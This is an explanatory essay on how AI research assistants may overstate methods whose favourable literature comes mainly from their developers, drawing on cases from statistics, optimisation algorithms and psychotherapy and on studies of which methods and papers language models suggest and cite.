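# How AI research assistants should weigh methods promoted mainly by their own developers

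## Prominence, adoption and merit, and how an assistant learns about each

Research assistants are AI systems built on language models that answer technical questions, often after searching the literature. Scientists and engineers use them to choose methods, such as which statistical test to run or which algorithm to try first. An assistant's advice depends on what people have written about each method, and for some methods the inventors wrote most of it. In those cases, a lot of favourable text is a poor guide to how many others use the method or how well it works.

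Suppose a researcher is planning a small trial and wants to know which test to use to compare survival rates in two groups. The choice can matter a good deal. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) discuss a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest. In the high-dose group, 1 of 34 children survived for 24 hours, compared with 7 of 34 in the standard-dose group. The investigators used Fisher's exact test, the traditional choice for small samples, and got a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. An exact unconditional test gives 0.028 on the same data.

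The gap arises because the tests consider different sets of possible results. Fisher's test treats the total number of survivors, eight, as fixed, and computes how probable each split of those eight would be if the dose made no difference. Only nine splits are possible. The two most lopsided (none in one group and eight in the other, either way round) have a combined probability of about 0.005, and adding the next pair (one and seven) brings it to 0.054. Because no value lies between these, a test that is allowed a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of only about 0.5% when there are eight survivors. Statisticians call such a test conservative, and it misses more real differences as a result. An unconditional test lets the number of survivors vary too, which gives 1,225 possible tables and a much finer scale of p-values. It limits false alarms by taking the worst case over the unknown survival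 rate. The trial's protocol should specify which test will be used, so that nobody runs both and keeps the smaller p-value.

In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) use an optimisation program to choose which outcomes count as significant. The program makes average power (the chance of detecting a real difference) as high as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate under its limit. In a version dated September 2026, they report power gains of up to 35% over Fisher's test and also compare their test with stronger rivals. But they ran the comparison themselves, and average power is what the test is designed to maximise, on the assumption that all combinations of success rates are equally likely. An assistant that finds only this paper has a well-argued case for the test but no independent assessment of it.

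Finding more documents about a method can mislead an assistant about how many people recommend it. For example, the two inventors of a test might write the original paper, a tutorial, the software manual, a review of the field and much of the encyclopedia article. A search returns all five documents, which agree, and the assistant reports that the test is "widely recommended". The documents seem to support that claim, but it is false because the recommendations all come from the same two people.

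### Visibility, use and quality

Prominence is how much space or how high a rank a method gets in a text or in an assistant's answer. Adoption is how often people outside the developer group use the method. The developer group is the people who introduced the method, plus their regular co-authors and students. Merit is how well the method does its job compared with the alternatives. To judge the merit of tests like those above, Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, first checks that a test's real false-alarm rate is close to the stated one, then prefers the most powerful of the tests that pass.

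Fisher's test is prominent and widely adopted. *Operating with Data*, a statistics tutorial for heart surgeons, says it is "never wrong" to use the test on unpaired data. *TRIAGE*, a review that covers methods for assessing medical AI, recommends it for small data sets but notes that it is conservative. When Baas and colleagues searched the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in July 2026, they found the test in roughly 25–30% of two-sample analyses of binary or categorical data, about 2,300 analyses. The test does less well on merit. Lydersen credits it with always keeping to its stated error rate, and in that sense "never wrong" is true, but faults it for having less power than it could. No developer group is responsible for the test's popularity, since Fisher published it in 1934 and others have kept it popular.

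Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) estimates the effect of a treatment, often from observational data. It models both who gets treated and their outcomes, then uses the first model to correct the second. Mark van der Laan, of the University of California at Berkeley, introduced it with a co-author in 2006. In *Application of targeted maximum likelihood estimation in public health and epidemiological studies*, Smith, Phillips and colleagues (2023) searched PubMed up to May 2022 and found 95 articles that developed the method or its software, eight tutorials, and 81 observational studies that applied it. Twenty of the 81 came from Berkeley, and most of the earliest had an author who was or had been in van der Laan's lab. The method was therefore prominent, with more papers developing or teaching it than observational studies using it. Adoption by others was smaller, at most 61 observational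 studies, but it was growing fast, with five or fewer applied papers a year until 2017 and 21 in 2021.

Those counts don't settle whether TMLE has merit, and neither could the review, because Smith and colleagues excluded papers that merely compared TMLE with other estimators. The theoretical case for TMLE is that its estimate approaches the right answer, given enough data, if either of its two models is correct. *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, which applied the method, notes that performance can suffer when both are wrong. The review also describes TMLE as a consistent top performer in a data competition that began in 2016. One of the review's four authors works in Berkeley's biostatistics division, which is a fair reason to look up the competition results, though not to disbelieve the remark. Expertise has meanwhile spread, and Talbot, Diop and colleagues,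 who wrote *Guidelines and Best Practices for the Use of Targeted Maximum Likelihood* (2025), work at universities including Laval, Bordeaux and Munich, though one of them, Miguel Angel Luque-Fernandez, also co-wrote the 2023 review.

A method is self-promoted if its favourable coverage comes largely from its developers, regardless of their motives or its quality. Almost every method fits this description when it is new. It becomes a worry when the method is no longer new and the coverage still comes from the same people. Critics have asked whether this is true of magnitude-based inference in sports science and nature-inspired optimisation algorithms in engineering.

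### Training and retrieval

A language model gains its general knowledge in training, when engineers adjust it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. One such collection, the open dataset *Dolma* (2024), contains three trillion tokens (words and parts of words) from web pages, code, social media, books, Wikipedia and about 40 million academic papers. Its makers cleaned the web pages by deleting paragraphs that recur from page to page, and they give the example of the byline under every article by the same author. Removing this repetition is sensible, but it can also delete the only line on a page that names its author.

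More specialised training sets can lose more information. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) describes a set of 1.88 million biomedical and life-science articles prepared for teaching models to summarise research. A filter removes competing-interest statements, funding statements and acknowledgements, because abstracts do not summarise those sections, and replaces every citation with a placeholder. Bibliographic details are kept in a separate field, but the model trains on the body of the article as input and the authors' abstract as the correct answer, so it learns to imitate the authors' account of their own work. Because abstracts can present results too favourably, the researchers scored 10,000 of them against the full articles. Support varied, with a median of 0.63 on one automatic measure and the bottom tenth below 0.47. Training on the better-supported abstracts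 produced better summaries than training on a random sample of the same size. This helps with abstracts that overstate their papers, but not with one-sided papers whose abstracts are faithful.

Engineers can label training texts with their origin. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) placed the web address, country and continent before each news article during training, and trained matching models on the same articles without those labels. They then asked both sets of models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census figures, and checked whether changing the country in the prompt shifted the model towards the right answer. Training with labels raised the success rate from 21.4% to 24.1% in the larger models and from 6.0% to 7.8% in the smaller ones. The gain is modest, and country is an easy label. It is harder to label whether a text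 was written by the inventor of the method it discusses, because that depends on both the writer and the subject, and a web address doesn't record it.

In retrieval, the assistant searches the web or a database when the user asks a question and places the documents it finds in the model's input. These may include the authors' names, depending on how the database was built. *Lit2Vec* (2026), a workflow for turning chemistry papers into a searchable collection, extracts titles, abstracts, headings and paragraphs from the full text and drops sections with little content. None of these items records the authors' relationship to the methods they discuss. Even when names are kept, someone has to compare them across documents and with the names on the method's original paper, which ordinary search does not do.

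*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that several retrieved copies may also derive from a single article, and notes that labels of origin let a system check for this even when nobody knows whether the article is reliable. In one experiment it covers, keeping such labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, so the labels alone accomplish little. Repetition matters because, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?*, repeating a claim from a less credible source could overturn models' preference for institutional sources. Users can't easily notice this because, as *Hidden Commitment* (2026) points out, when documents conflict they see the answer but not the conflict or the source the model favoured.

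### Why developers cite themselves

Self-citation is common. *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (2016) found that 9.4% of 8.2 million references were self-citations, with the highest rate in molecular biology and the lowest in classical studies. An assistant that can see names and reference lists would therefore often be wrong if it distrusted every method whose developers keep citing their own papers.

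Much of developers' promotion of their own methods is also proper. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) notes that researchers should credit their own earlier work as they would anyone else's, before it discusses opportunistic self-citation. Penders (2018), in *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing*, adds that self-citation shows readers how a line of work has advanced step by step, and that small fields will legitimately have more of it. If only a dozen people work on a problem, anyone who writes about it will cite their own work and that of people they know. Developers also often know their method best, which is a simple explanation for the many early TMLE studies with an author from van der Laan's lab. Wikipedia's help page for researchers, *Wikipedia editing for researchers, scholars, and academics*, encourages experts to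 repair articles in their own field, but tells them to declare conflicts of interest and to cite their own writings sparingly.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2023), which covers more than 63 million articles. The abstracts of citing and cited papers were more similar when authors cited themselves than when they cited strangers. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière take this as a sign that self-citations are relevant, which is reasonable but a little generous, since people also reuse their own phrasing. The similarity was weaker among the heaviest self-citers, which suggests that some of their self-citations are padding.

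Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also distinguish the share of an author's references that go to the author's own work from the share of a work's citations that come from its own authors. The share of citations starts high for almost any researcher, because nobody else knows the papers yet, and falls as others discover them. A new method will therefore look self-promoted on that measure however modestly its developers behave. Authors directly control the share of their own references, and Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière recommend that rate to anyone looking for odd behaviour. A high value on either measure is a reason to check further, but neither can show that the method is bad.

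### Two opposite errors

If an assistant repeats inflated claims about a method's standing, the user can end up choosing it even though colleagues may not recognise it and it may work less well than the usual method. The user's paper then adds to the method's real outside adoption, and the harm can compound when another assistant finds that paper.

An assistant can also overlook a good method because few people use it. Leaving out or demoting a method that was the right recommendation is false suppression. The methods most exposed to it are minority methods, which appear in only a small share of the studies where they could be used. Exact unconditional tests seem to be an example, since Baas and colleagues' chart of tests in the trial registry has no category for them. Some outside researchers do use them. *Comparative analysis of public and expert perceptions of electrified vehicles* uses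 Boschloo's test, an unconditional test from 1970, for its greater power, and runs it with a free software library. But an assistant that went by number of users would recommend only Fisher's test. Lydersen lists only one drawback of the unconditional tests, the computing they need in moderate and large samples.

That endorsement needs the same scrutiny as any other. Lydersen also co-wrote the 2011 article, and both documents use the epinephrine trial, so they count as little more than one opinion. Baas and colleagues, a separate team, agree that Fisher's test is too cautious, but they also cite earlier work in which a badly chosen unconditional test had less power than Fisher's. A method's rarity is therefore no better a reason to prefer it than its popularity.

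The obvious way to correct either error makes the other more likely. If an assistant discounts whatever developers write, it will repeat fewer inflated claims, but it will have almost no evidence about a good method that is two years old. If it trusts developers because they know their method best, the problem of the five agreeing documents returns. For the researcher with 34 patients in each group, an answer that avoided both errors would present Fisher's test as the one colleagues will expect, an exact unconditional test as an option that usually has more power, and the integer-programming test as a promising new method whose favourable results come from its developers.

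## How developers' own writing raises a method's standing: cases from statistics, engineering and medicine

A method's first paper is nearly always favourable. Its authors choose the test problems and the rival methods, and they know how to get the best out of their own. In *Beyond metaphors*, Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026) describe how developers of new optimisation algorithms commonly compare them with outdated or poorly tuned rivals on easy problems, and report that the new algorithm wins. Readers can easily discount one such paper, but this becomes harder when the developers also supply the software, the reviews and the reference articles.

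### Software, tutorials and reviews

Software can do more than papers to popularize a method. Will Hopkins and Alan Batterham developed magnitude-based inference (MBI), a way of interpreting small experiments, and offered it as free spreadsheets. It became popular in their field, sports science. In *Advice on the Use of MBI*, Hopkins and Batterham (2018) point out that medical researchers had been publishing much the same calculation since 1994, and that other researchers have cited those articles far less than their own. They attribute the difference to tools, because the medical articles explained how to think about the results but gave readers no way to calculate them. Sports scientists also work with smaller samples, so they may have needed the method more. Either way, much the same calculation caught on in one field and not in the other, so its adoption can't have depended on merit alone.

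Developers are also the obvious people to ask for a review or a handbook chapter, since they know the subject well. In 2009 Hopkins, Batterham and two colleagues published *Progressive statistics for studies in sports medicine and exercise science*, and Hopkins and Batterham still refer readers to it for details of MBI. A student looking for general advice on statistics can therefore come across the method in what looks like a neutral guide. Critics of self-promoted methods also cite their own overviews. When Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo recommend designing algorithms automatically, they cite a handbook chapter that Stützle co-wrote, which may be the best source available but isn't independent support for their recommendation.

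### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline allows editors to cite their own publications if the citation is relevant, meets the site's content policies and doesn't give the work undue emphasis. Under the guideline, editors who are in doubt should propose the change on the article's talk page and let others decide. Adding many references to one's own papers and none to other people's counts as spamming. The page history shows which account made each edit, but readers rarely check it, and an account name may not identify its owner.

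Wikipedia's article on harmony search, an optimisation algorithm modelled on improvising musicians, is one example. On *Talk:Harmony search*, an editor complained in 2007 that the article didn't describe the algorithm and had at most two or three major contributors. Another wrote in 2008 that papers on the method cited themselves a lot. The page also carries a notice that one contributor may have a personal or professional connection to the subject, which doesn't prove that there was one. These are the opinions of mostly anonymous editors, so they are weak evidence about the algorithm itself. In 2018 a deletion discussion ended with the article becoming a redirect. One editor had argued for keeping it, with the criticism clearly cited, because a literature search would still turn up so many favourable papers that newcomers would be misled. That was a good argument, since the favourable papers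 are still there and the article can no longer carry the warning.

A Wikipedia article can also change what scientists write. Thompson and Hanley tested this with a randomised experiment in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017, last revised August 2019). They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, then uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest as a control group. They compared the wording of all 43 with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, using a score that rises when two texts share words, especially rare ones. For each topic, they compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from the six months starting three months after it.

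Papers drifted away from the topics whose articles were held back, as chemists' interests moved on. Relative to that drift, uploading an article raised the average similarity by 0.033 percentage points, from a base of about 1.5%. The increase is small because most chemistry papers have nothing to do with any given article. Thompson and Hanley estimate that the number of closely related papers rose by about 7%, and that each article influenced roughly 250 papers across all publishers, at least slightly. The effect was largest in introductions. It was about half as large in methods sections, where the evidence for it was weak. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Wikipedia changes a topic's prominence than that it changes which methods people adopt.

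The references in the uploaded articles also received 91% more citations than those in the articles held back, a result that matters more to a developer who adds a paper to the page. But the analysis had only 107 observations. Two statistical models designed for counts found a clear effect, while an ordinary regression found a smaller one that chance could explain. A few heavily cited papers may account for much of the 91%.

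Thompson and Hanley also wrote 45 articles on econometrics. These got less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles, too few for the experiment to detect an effect. A page on an obscure statistical test may likewise influence few human readers, but a language model can still learn from it because training collections such as Dolma include Wikipedia.

### New names for old ideas

When an old method gets a new name, someone who searches for that name will at first find mostly the developers' papers and miss decades of work on the older method, including its known weaknesses. New names can also make a field look more varied than it is. If an assistant lists five algorithms and four of them are versions of the fifth, the user really has only one option. Sometimes a method is renamed after people have criticised it, and they continue to associate the criticism only with the old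 name.

### Magnitude-based inference in sports science

A sports scientist who studies elite athletes may be able to recruit only ten or twenty. With so few, a standard significance test will often miss a real improvement, and journals may reject the study. Magnitude-based inference (MBI) was meant to get more information from such small samples. Its critics accept that this was a reasonable aim. In *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science*, Lohse, Sainani and colleagues (2020) say MBI may have helped researchers think about more than whether p is below 0.05.

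The developers supplied spreadsheets and verbal explanations but no formal mathematical description. Welsh and Knight (2015), in *Magnitude-based Inference*, therefore worked the formulas out from the spreadsheets and reproduced the results in their own code. The user first chooses the smallest effect that matters, δ, usually 0.2 standard deviations. Effects above δ count as beneficial, effects below −δ as harmful, and anything between as trivial. The spreadsheet then computes two quantities:

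chance of benefit = 1 − G((δ − D) / SE)

chance of harm = G((−δ − D) / SE)

D is the observed difference between the groups, SE is its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and G is the cumulative Student's t distribution, which is used in the ordinary t-test. Subtracting the chances of benefit and harm from 100% gives the chance that the effect is trivial. The spreadsheet labels a chance of 25–75% "possibly", 75–95% "likely" and 95–99.5% "very likely". If the chances of benefit and harm are both too high, it labels the result "unclear".

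Welsh and Knight ran the spreadsheet's own example, which has 20 athletes in each group. The ordinary p-value was 0.12 and the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 14, which is weak evidence of any effect. With δ set at 4.41, MBI gave a 72% chance of benefit, a 27% chance of a trivial effect and about a 1% chance of harm. The spreadsheet gives two verdicts. The "mechanistic" verdict, intended for questions with no direct practical use, allows a 5% chance of harm and was "possibly positive". The "clinical" verdict, for treatments people might adopt, allows only 0.5% and was "unclear, get more data". A researcher who raised the clinical limit to 5% would get "possibly beneficial" from the same data.

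Welsh and Knight's main objection is that the 72% is one minus the p-value from a test of whether the effect is larger than δ, and a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true. Calling an effect "likely" beneficial amounts to passing that test at a threshold of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. They also rejected the advice that MBI studies need only about 30% of the usual sample size. They recommended either an ordinary confidence interval or a full Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an explicit statement of what the researcher believed beforehand.

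In *The Problem with "Magnitude-based Inference"*, Sainani (2018) tested the developers' claim that magnitude-based inference (MBI) makes fewer errors than standard testing. She reran their simulation code, then corrected what she considered mistakes in how they defined an error. At the small and moderate sample sizes they recommended, MBI missed fewer real effects than a standard test, but its false-positive rate was two to six times as high.

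Hopkins and Batterham reject Sainani's definitions. If the true effect is trivial and an MBI analysis classes it as "possibly positive, possibly trivial", Sainani counts a false positive. Hopkins and Batterham see no error, because the result allowed for a trivial effect. Their argument is reasonable if the wording is taken literally. Whether that matters depends on how researchers read "possibly", which Lohse and colleagues investigated.

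They reviewed 232 sports science papers that used MBI. The median study with more than one group had 10 people per group, and only 15% of papers reported planning their sample size in advance. In 38% of the papers, researchers treated "possibly" as enough to claim an effect, and in another 43% they required "likely". Nobody required "very likely". One team wrote that with this approach "our sample size is not limiting". In practice, then, researchers were using MBI as a significance test with a lenient threshold, and Sainani's definition fits what they did better than the developers' does.

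At least 78% also used the standard δ of 0.2, and only 7% used the stricter clinical version, although many were testing treatments on people. Lohse and colleagues calculated how often typical settings would produce a false finding. The rates below are for studies that measure two groups before and after a treatment that has no effect.

| Study | False "possibly" or stronger | False "likely" or stronger | False p < 0.05 |
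|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people per group | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| 20 people per group | 52% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 per group, harm limit of 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 10 per group, ten independent tests | 99% | 82% | 40% |

The third row partly supports the developers, because MBI with a strict harm limit does about as well as a standard test on false positives, but only 8% of the papers used that limit. The last row is closer to real practice and, if anything, understates the problem, because the median paper reported 30 tests.

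Lohse and colleagues conclude that MBI promoted small studies, which goes further than their data. They had no comparison group of sports science papers that didn't use MBI, and they acknowledge that small samples are common throughout the field. The developers' own writing is better evidence. Hopkins and Batterham say their tools let researchers publish "previously unpublishable effects from small samples", and they regard this as a benefit. They argue that small studies can later be pooled, and that the pooled estimate will be too high if journals print only significant results. They add that doctoral students who work with elite athletes can't get large samples and shouldn't lose their careers over it. The point about pooling is sound, but a journal could publish the same small studies with a plain confidence interval and no verdict.

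The name became an issue in 2018, when the editor of *Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise* told his associate editors not to accept papers that used MBI. Hopkins and Batterham advised authors to describe their results as "reference Bayesian with a dispersed uniform prior", and said the editor should then have no objection. A prior is what the researcher believes about an effect before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats every size of effect as equally plausible, so a training plan that doubles a runner's speed is as believable as one that adds 1%. Under that assumption MBI's percentages are probabilities, and Hopkins and Batterham cite medical articles and a comment by the statistician Roderick Little in support. Welsh and Knight also accept that the calculation can be read as approximately Bayesian. The label is therefore defensible, but the assumption is a poor one for a study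 of ten athletes in a field where most real effects are small, because it makes large chance results look credible.

The new description would also have been new to the method's users, since none of the 232 papers called its analysis Bayesian. In late 2019 MBI acquired another name, magnitude-based decisions, but a Google Scholar search on 7 May 2020 for papers since the start of that year still found 55 results for the old name and 17 for the new one. An assistant that had learned the objections to "magnitude-based inference" could see the method described as Bayesian or as "magnitude-based decisions" and mistake it for a different method that had drawn none.

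The three critiques aren't fully independent of one another either, because Knight and Sainani are both among the 2020 review's six authors. This overlap matters less than it would for a set of recommendations, because the main criticism is arithmetic, and anyone can check it by rerunning the code that Lohse and colleagues published.

### Wolves, cuckoos and musicians

Engineers often have to choose many settings at once, such as the dimensions of every beam in a bridge. When no exact method can find the best combination in reasonable time, they use metaheuristics, general search strategies that look for a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. Some classic metaheuristics took ideas from nature. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and randomly alter them, and keep the better ones. According to a 2026 comment by Camacho-Villalón and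 colleagues, developers have since published more than 500 algorithms based on metaphors, such as zombies and black holes.

The grey wolf optimizer, from 2014, is among the best known, with 8,468 citations on Google Scholar by June 2022. Its developers describe a pack in which alpha, beta and delta wolves lead the hunt. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, rewrote it in ordinary mathematical terms. The three leading wolves are the three best solutions found in the current round. For each candidate, the algorithm computes one point from each leader, then moves the candidate to the average of the three points:

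new position = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

They compared this with particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995 and moves each candidate towards the best solutions that it and its neighbours have found. A 2011 version averages three points for each candidate in the same way: its current position, a point shifted towards its own best solution, and a point shifted towards its neighbours' best. It then picks a random point in a sphere around the average. A family of simpler swarm methods from 2008 already used a weighted average of good solutions as the new position, without the sphere.

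The grey wolf optimizer differs from particle swarm optimisation (PSO) in that all its candidate solutions follow the same three leaders. This concentrates the search near good solutions but makes it easier to get stuck. The developers reported that problem with their first version and fixed it by adding random disturbances that shrink as the search goes on. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the grey wolf optimizer "is PSO". "A close variant of PSO" would be safer, since small changes can affect how well an algorithm performs. But the developers presented the wolves as the source of the novelty, and the wolf analogy explains little of the design, which uses two of the seven steps of a wolf hunt described in the original paper.

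The same developer group later published the whale optimization algorithm. According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, it combines the formulas of the group's grey wolf optimizer and its moth-based algorithm. A search for nature-inspired methods therefore makes the wolf, moth and whale algorithms look like three separate successes, each with its own literature, although the code for all three is on one website.

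Cuckoo search takes its terms from cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. An egg is a candidate solution, and a cuckoo's flight is a random change to it, usually small and occasionally very large. The new solution replaces an existing one if it is better. In the 2026 comment, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues describe the method as essentially a variation of evolution strategies, with one component from differential evolution, another established method. Evolution strategies date from the 1960s and 1970s and also change solutions at random and keep the better ones.

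Critics have gone furthest with harmony search, which keeps a "memory" of good solutions. To make a new solution, it takes each variable's value from the memory, sometimes adjusting it slightly, and sometimes picks a value at random instead. The new solution replaces the worst one in the memory if it is better. In evolution strategies' terms, the memory is a population, taking values from it is recombination, adjusting them is mutation, and replacing the worst member is selection. In *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm*, Weyland (2015) formally proves that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. The best possible evolution strategy will therefore always do at least as well as the best possible harmony search, though an engineer would still have to find that strategy.

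Zong Woo Geem, who developed harmony search, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* (2010). He argues that harmony search and evolution strategies each have unique features, and that an algorithm survives because of its performance, whether or not it is novel. Weyland's later proof weakens the argument about uniqueness. The argument about performance is right but limited. An engineer designing a bridge has no reason to care whether an idea is new, and a renamed version of a good algorithm may also be good. The proof concerns originality and leaves open whether harmony search is a sensible choice for a given problem.

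Developers of new metaphor-based algorithms also often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that every optimisation algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so none can be best at everything. Some developers conclude that the field will always need new algorithms. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues rightly call this a misunderstanding. The theorems apply to the new algorithm too, and give no reason to expect it to do better on any particular problem.

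The critics also have methods of their own. Dorigo helped invent ant colony optimisation, a metaphor-based algorithm that the 2026 comment lists among the truly novel ones, and all three authors built software for automated design, which they recommend in place of metaphors. Their stake in these methods hardly affects the finding about wolves, because anyone can check their equations line by line, but it is more of a reason for caution about their recommendation. Their comment names only about 15 algorithms that researchers have analysed in detail, mostly popular ones. The other 480 or so may be no more original, but nobody has shown this for each of them.

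One group of developers checked its own method. In 2008, Dan Simon introduced biogeography-based optimisation, which is modelled on how species spread between islands. Three years later, he and his colleagues showed that it was a generalisation of an existing type of genetic algorithm. An assistant that treated everything developers write as promotion would discount that paper.

### Treatments tested by their developers

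In medicine, the people who develop a treatment often run its first trials, and sometimes also review them. Multisystemic therapy is a well-documented case. Scott Henggeler, Charles Borduin and their colleagues developed it in the United States for teenagers with serious behaviour problems, including young offenders. Therapists work intensively with the teenager's family, school and friends for several months.

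Curtis, Ronan and Borduin (2004), in *Multisystemic Treatment*, combined the results of seven main outcome studies with 708 participants. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations in favour of the therapy, which researchers usually call moderate. The effect was 0.81 when the therapists were graduate students, whom the developers typically supervised, but only 0.26 when they were ordinary community therapists. Borduin deserves credit for co-writing a review that reported this difference, which readers could not have seen from the average alone.

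A review by outsiders was less favourable. In *Multisystemic Therapy for social, emotional, and behavioral problems in youth aged 10–17*, Littell, Popa and Forsythe (2005) reviewed eight randomised trials from the United States, Canada and Norway and found the evidence inconclusive. The pooled results tended to favour the therapy, but not by more than chance could explain. The developers disputed the review's methods. The two reviews included different studies and measured different outcomes, so their different findings can't be attributed to authorship alone.

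Psychotherapy researchers call an investigator's preference for one treatment "allegiance". They usually infer it from the trial report, such as from whether the investigators developed the treatment, argued for it in the introduction or trained its therapists. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and how well the favoured treatment did. The link is consistent, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in results.

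Bias is one possible cause. Investigators might choose a weak comparison treatment or emphasise the outcomes that went well, without meaning to mislead. Or they might favour a treatment because it really is better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this second explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, using 29 comparisons between therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder that appear to work equally well. If researchers simply preferred better treatments, their allegiance should have made no difference here, but it explained 12% of the variation in outcomes.

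That result does not rule out a third explanation, that developers deliver their own treatment better. They choose motivated therapists, supervise them closely and notice when someone departs from the method. Two therapies could be equally good on average, yet each could work best when its supporters deliver it. The multisystemic therapy results fit this explanation well, because the graduate students had closer supervision than the community therapists. They also fit the bias explanation, because the developers were more involved in the studies with graduate students. To separate the two, researchers would need trials in which the developers train and supervise the therapists while outsiders assign the patients, measure the outcomes and analyse the data.

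A clinic can decide whether to offer the therapy before those trials are done. If its own staff will deliver the therapy without the developers' supervision, 0.26 is a better guide than 0.81 to the results it can expect, whichever explanation is right.

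## Whether language models repeat the inflated standing

A clinic manager who asks an AI research assistant about multisystemic therapy could hear about the developers' favourable results or an inconclusive review by outside researchers. The answer depends on how the underlying language model handles a literature that the developers partly wrote. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether models pass on the inflated standing of real methods promoted by their developers, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of what models suggest, cite and repeat.

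Those studies seem to conflict. In most of them, models favor whatever is already common, which should hurt a method that few outsiders use. But in 2024, a few documents from one research team led several chatbots to describe an invented disease as real.

### Familiar suggestions

In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) extracted the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer-science papers. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 only the research question, asked how to investigate it, and compared the suggestions with the methods in the papers.

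The suggestions differed most from the papers in whose AI systems the experiments would use. The papers had an effective number of 1,232 systems, while the suggestions had 59 to 96. (An effective number is how many equally common systems would give the same variety, so a long list dominated by a few names scores low.) The share of academic and other lesser-known systems that appeared only once was 23 to 24 percentage points lower in the suggestions than in the papers, while the share of academic systems that had appeared in several papers was 4 to 6 points higher.

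So the models left out work that nobody had reused, not academic work in general. A developer group can reuse its own method in paper after paper, and a model that responds to frequency would presumably treat this much like reuse by other researchers.

The drop from 1,232 is less alarming than it looks. Some of the one-off systems were probably invented in the sampled papers, so no model could have suggested them. Carlon and colleagues also didn't judge the quality of the suggestions, and a well-tested default is often the right place to start. The study doesn't show how far an assistant would narrow a choice in statistics or medicine, where a typical question might have five reasonable answers rather than a thousand.

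The closest evidence from engineering is about programming. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library (a ready-made package of code). All eight used the same three libraries most often, and each used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. In up to 45% of tasks, a model loaded NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, even though the reference solution didn't use it.

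An unnecessary library usually does little harm, but a poor choice of programming language can do more. Twist and colleagues asked language models to write the initial code for projects that need speed, such as a trading platform. The models used Python 58% of the time, although it is slow for such work, and never used Rust, which is faster. The researchers also asked the models to rank the best libraries and languages for each project, and the rankings poorly predicted what the models used in their own code. An assistant might likewise recommend an exact unconditional test and then write a script that runs Fisher's exact test.

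The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. More importantly, NumPy really is popular, with vast numbers of users who didn't develop it. The experiment therefore shows models overusing a widely adopted method, but it doesn't test how they treat one that only looks widely adopted.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a similar narrowing in the kinds of study that models propose. Models more often proposed connecting or unifying existing approaches, while human researchers' ideas covered a broader range. This held across model families and scientific fields, but the finding is about types of idea, so it doesn't show which methods the models would choose to connect.

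### Which papers models cite

Models might repeatedly cite the same work because they have encountered its name often, or because they favor something in its text. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tried to isolate the second possibility. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small AI model to imitate a larger one. To remove nearly every sign of status, they kept each paper's title and abstract but invented its authors, randomized its year, and hid its venue and citation count. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model was given 30 papers drawn at random and could cite at most ten.

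Under these rules, if a model chose at random, a paper would have a one-in-four chance of appearing among the 30 in any one task and then about a one-in-three chance of being cited, or about one in twelve overall. The chance that it would get no citation in any of the 120 tasks is (11/12)¹²⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Yet each of the eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. The twelve most popular papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice.

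The models mostly agreed on the favourites, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between their preferences. Models from different companies agreed nearly as closely as models from the same one. Spreading the tasks evenly over all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess concentration, and the best mixture the researchers could find removed about 45%. Getting the same answer from three assistants is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

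In trial runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. An assistant that can list everything may treat methods fairly evenly, but most users want one or two recommendations.

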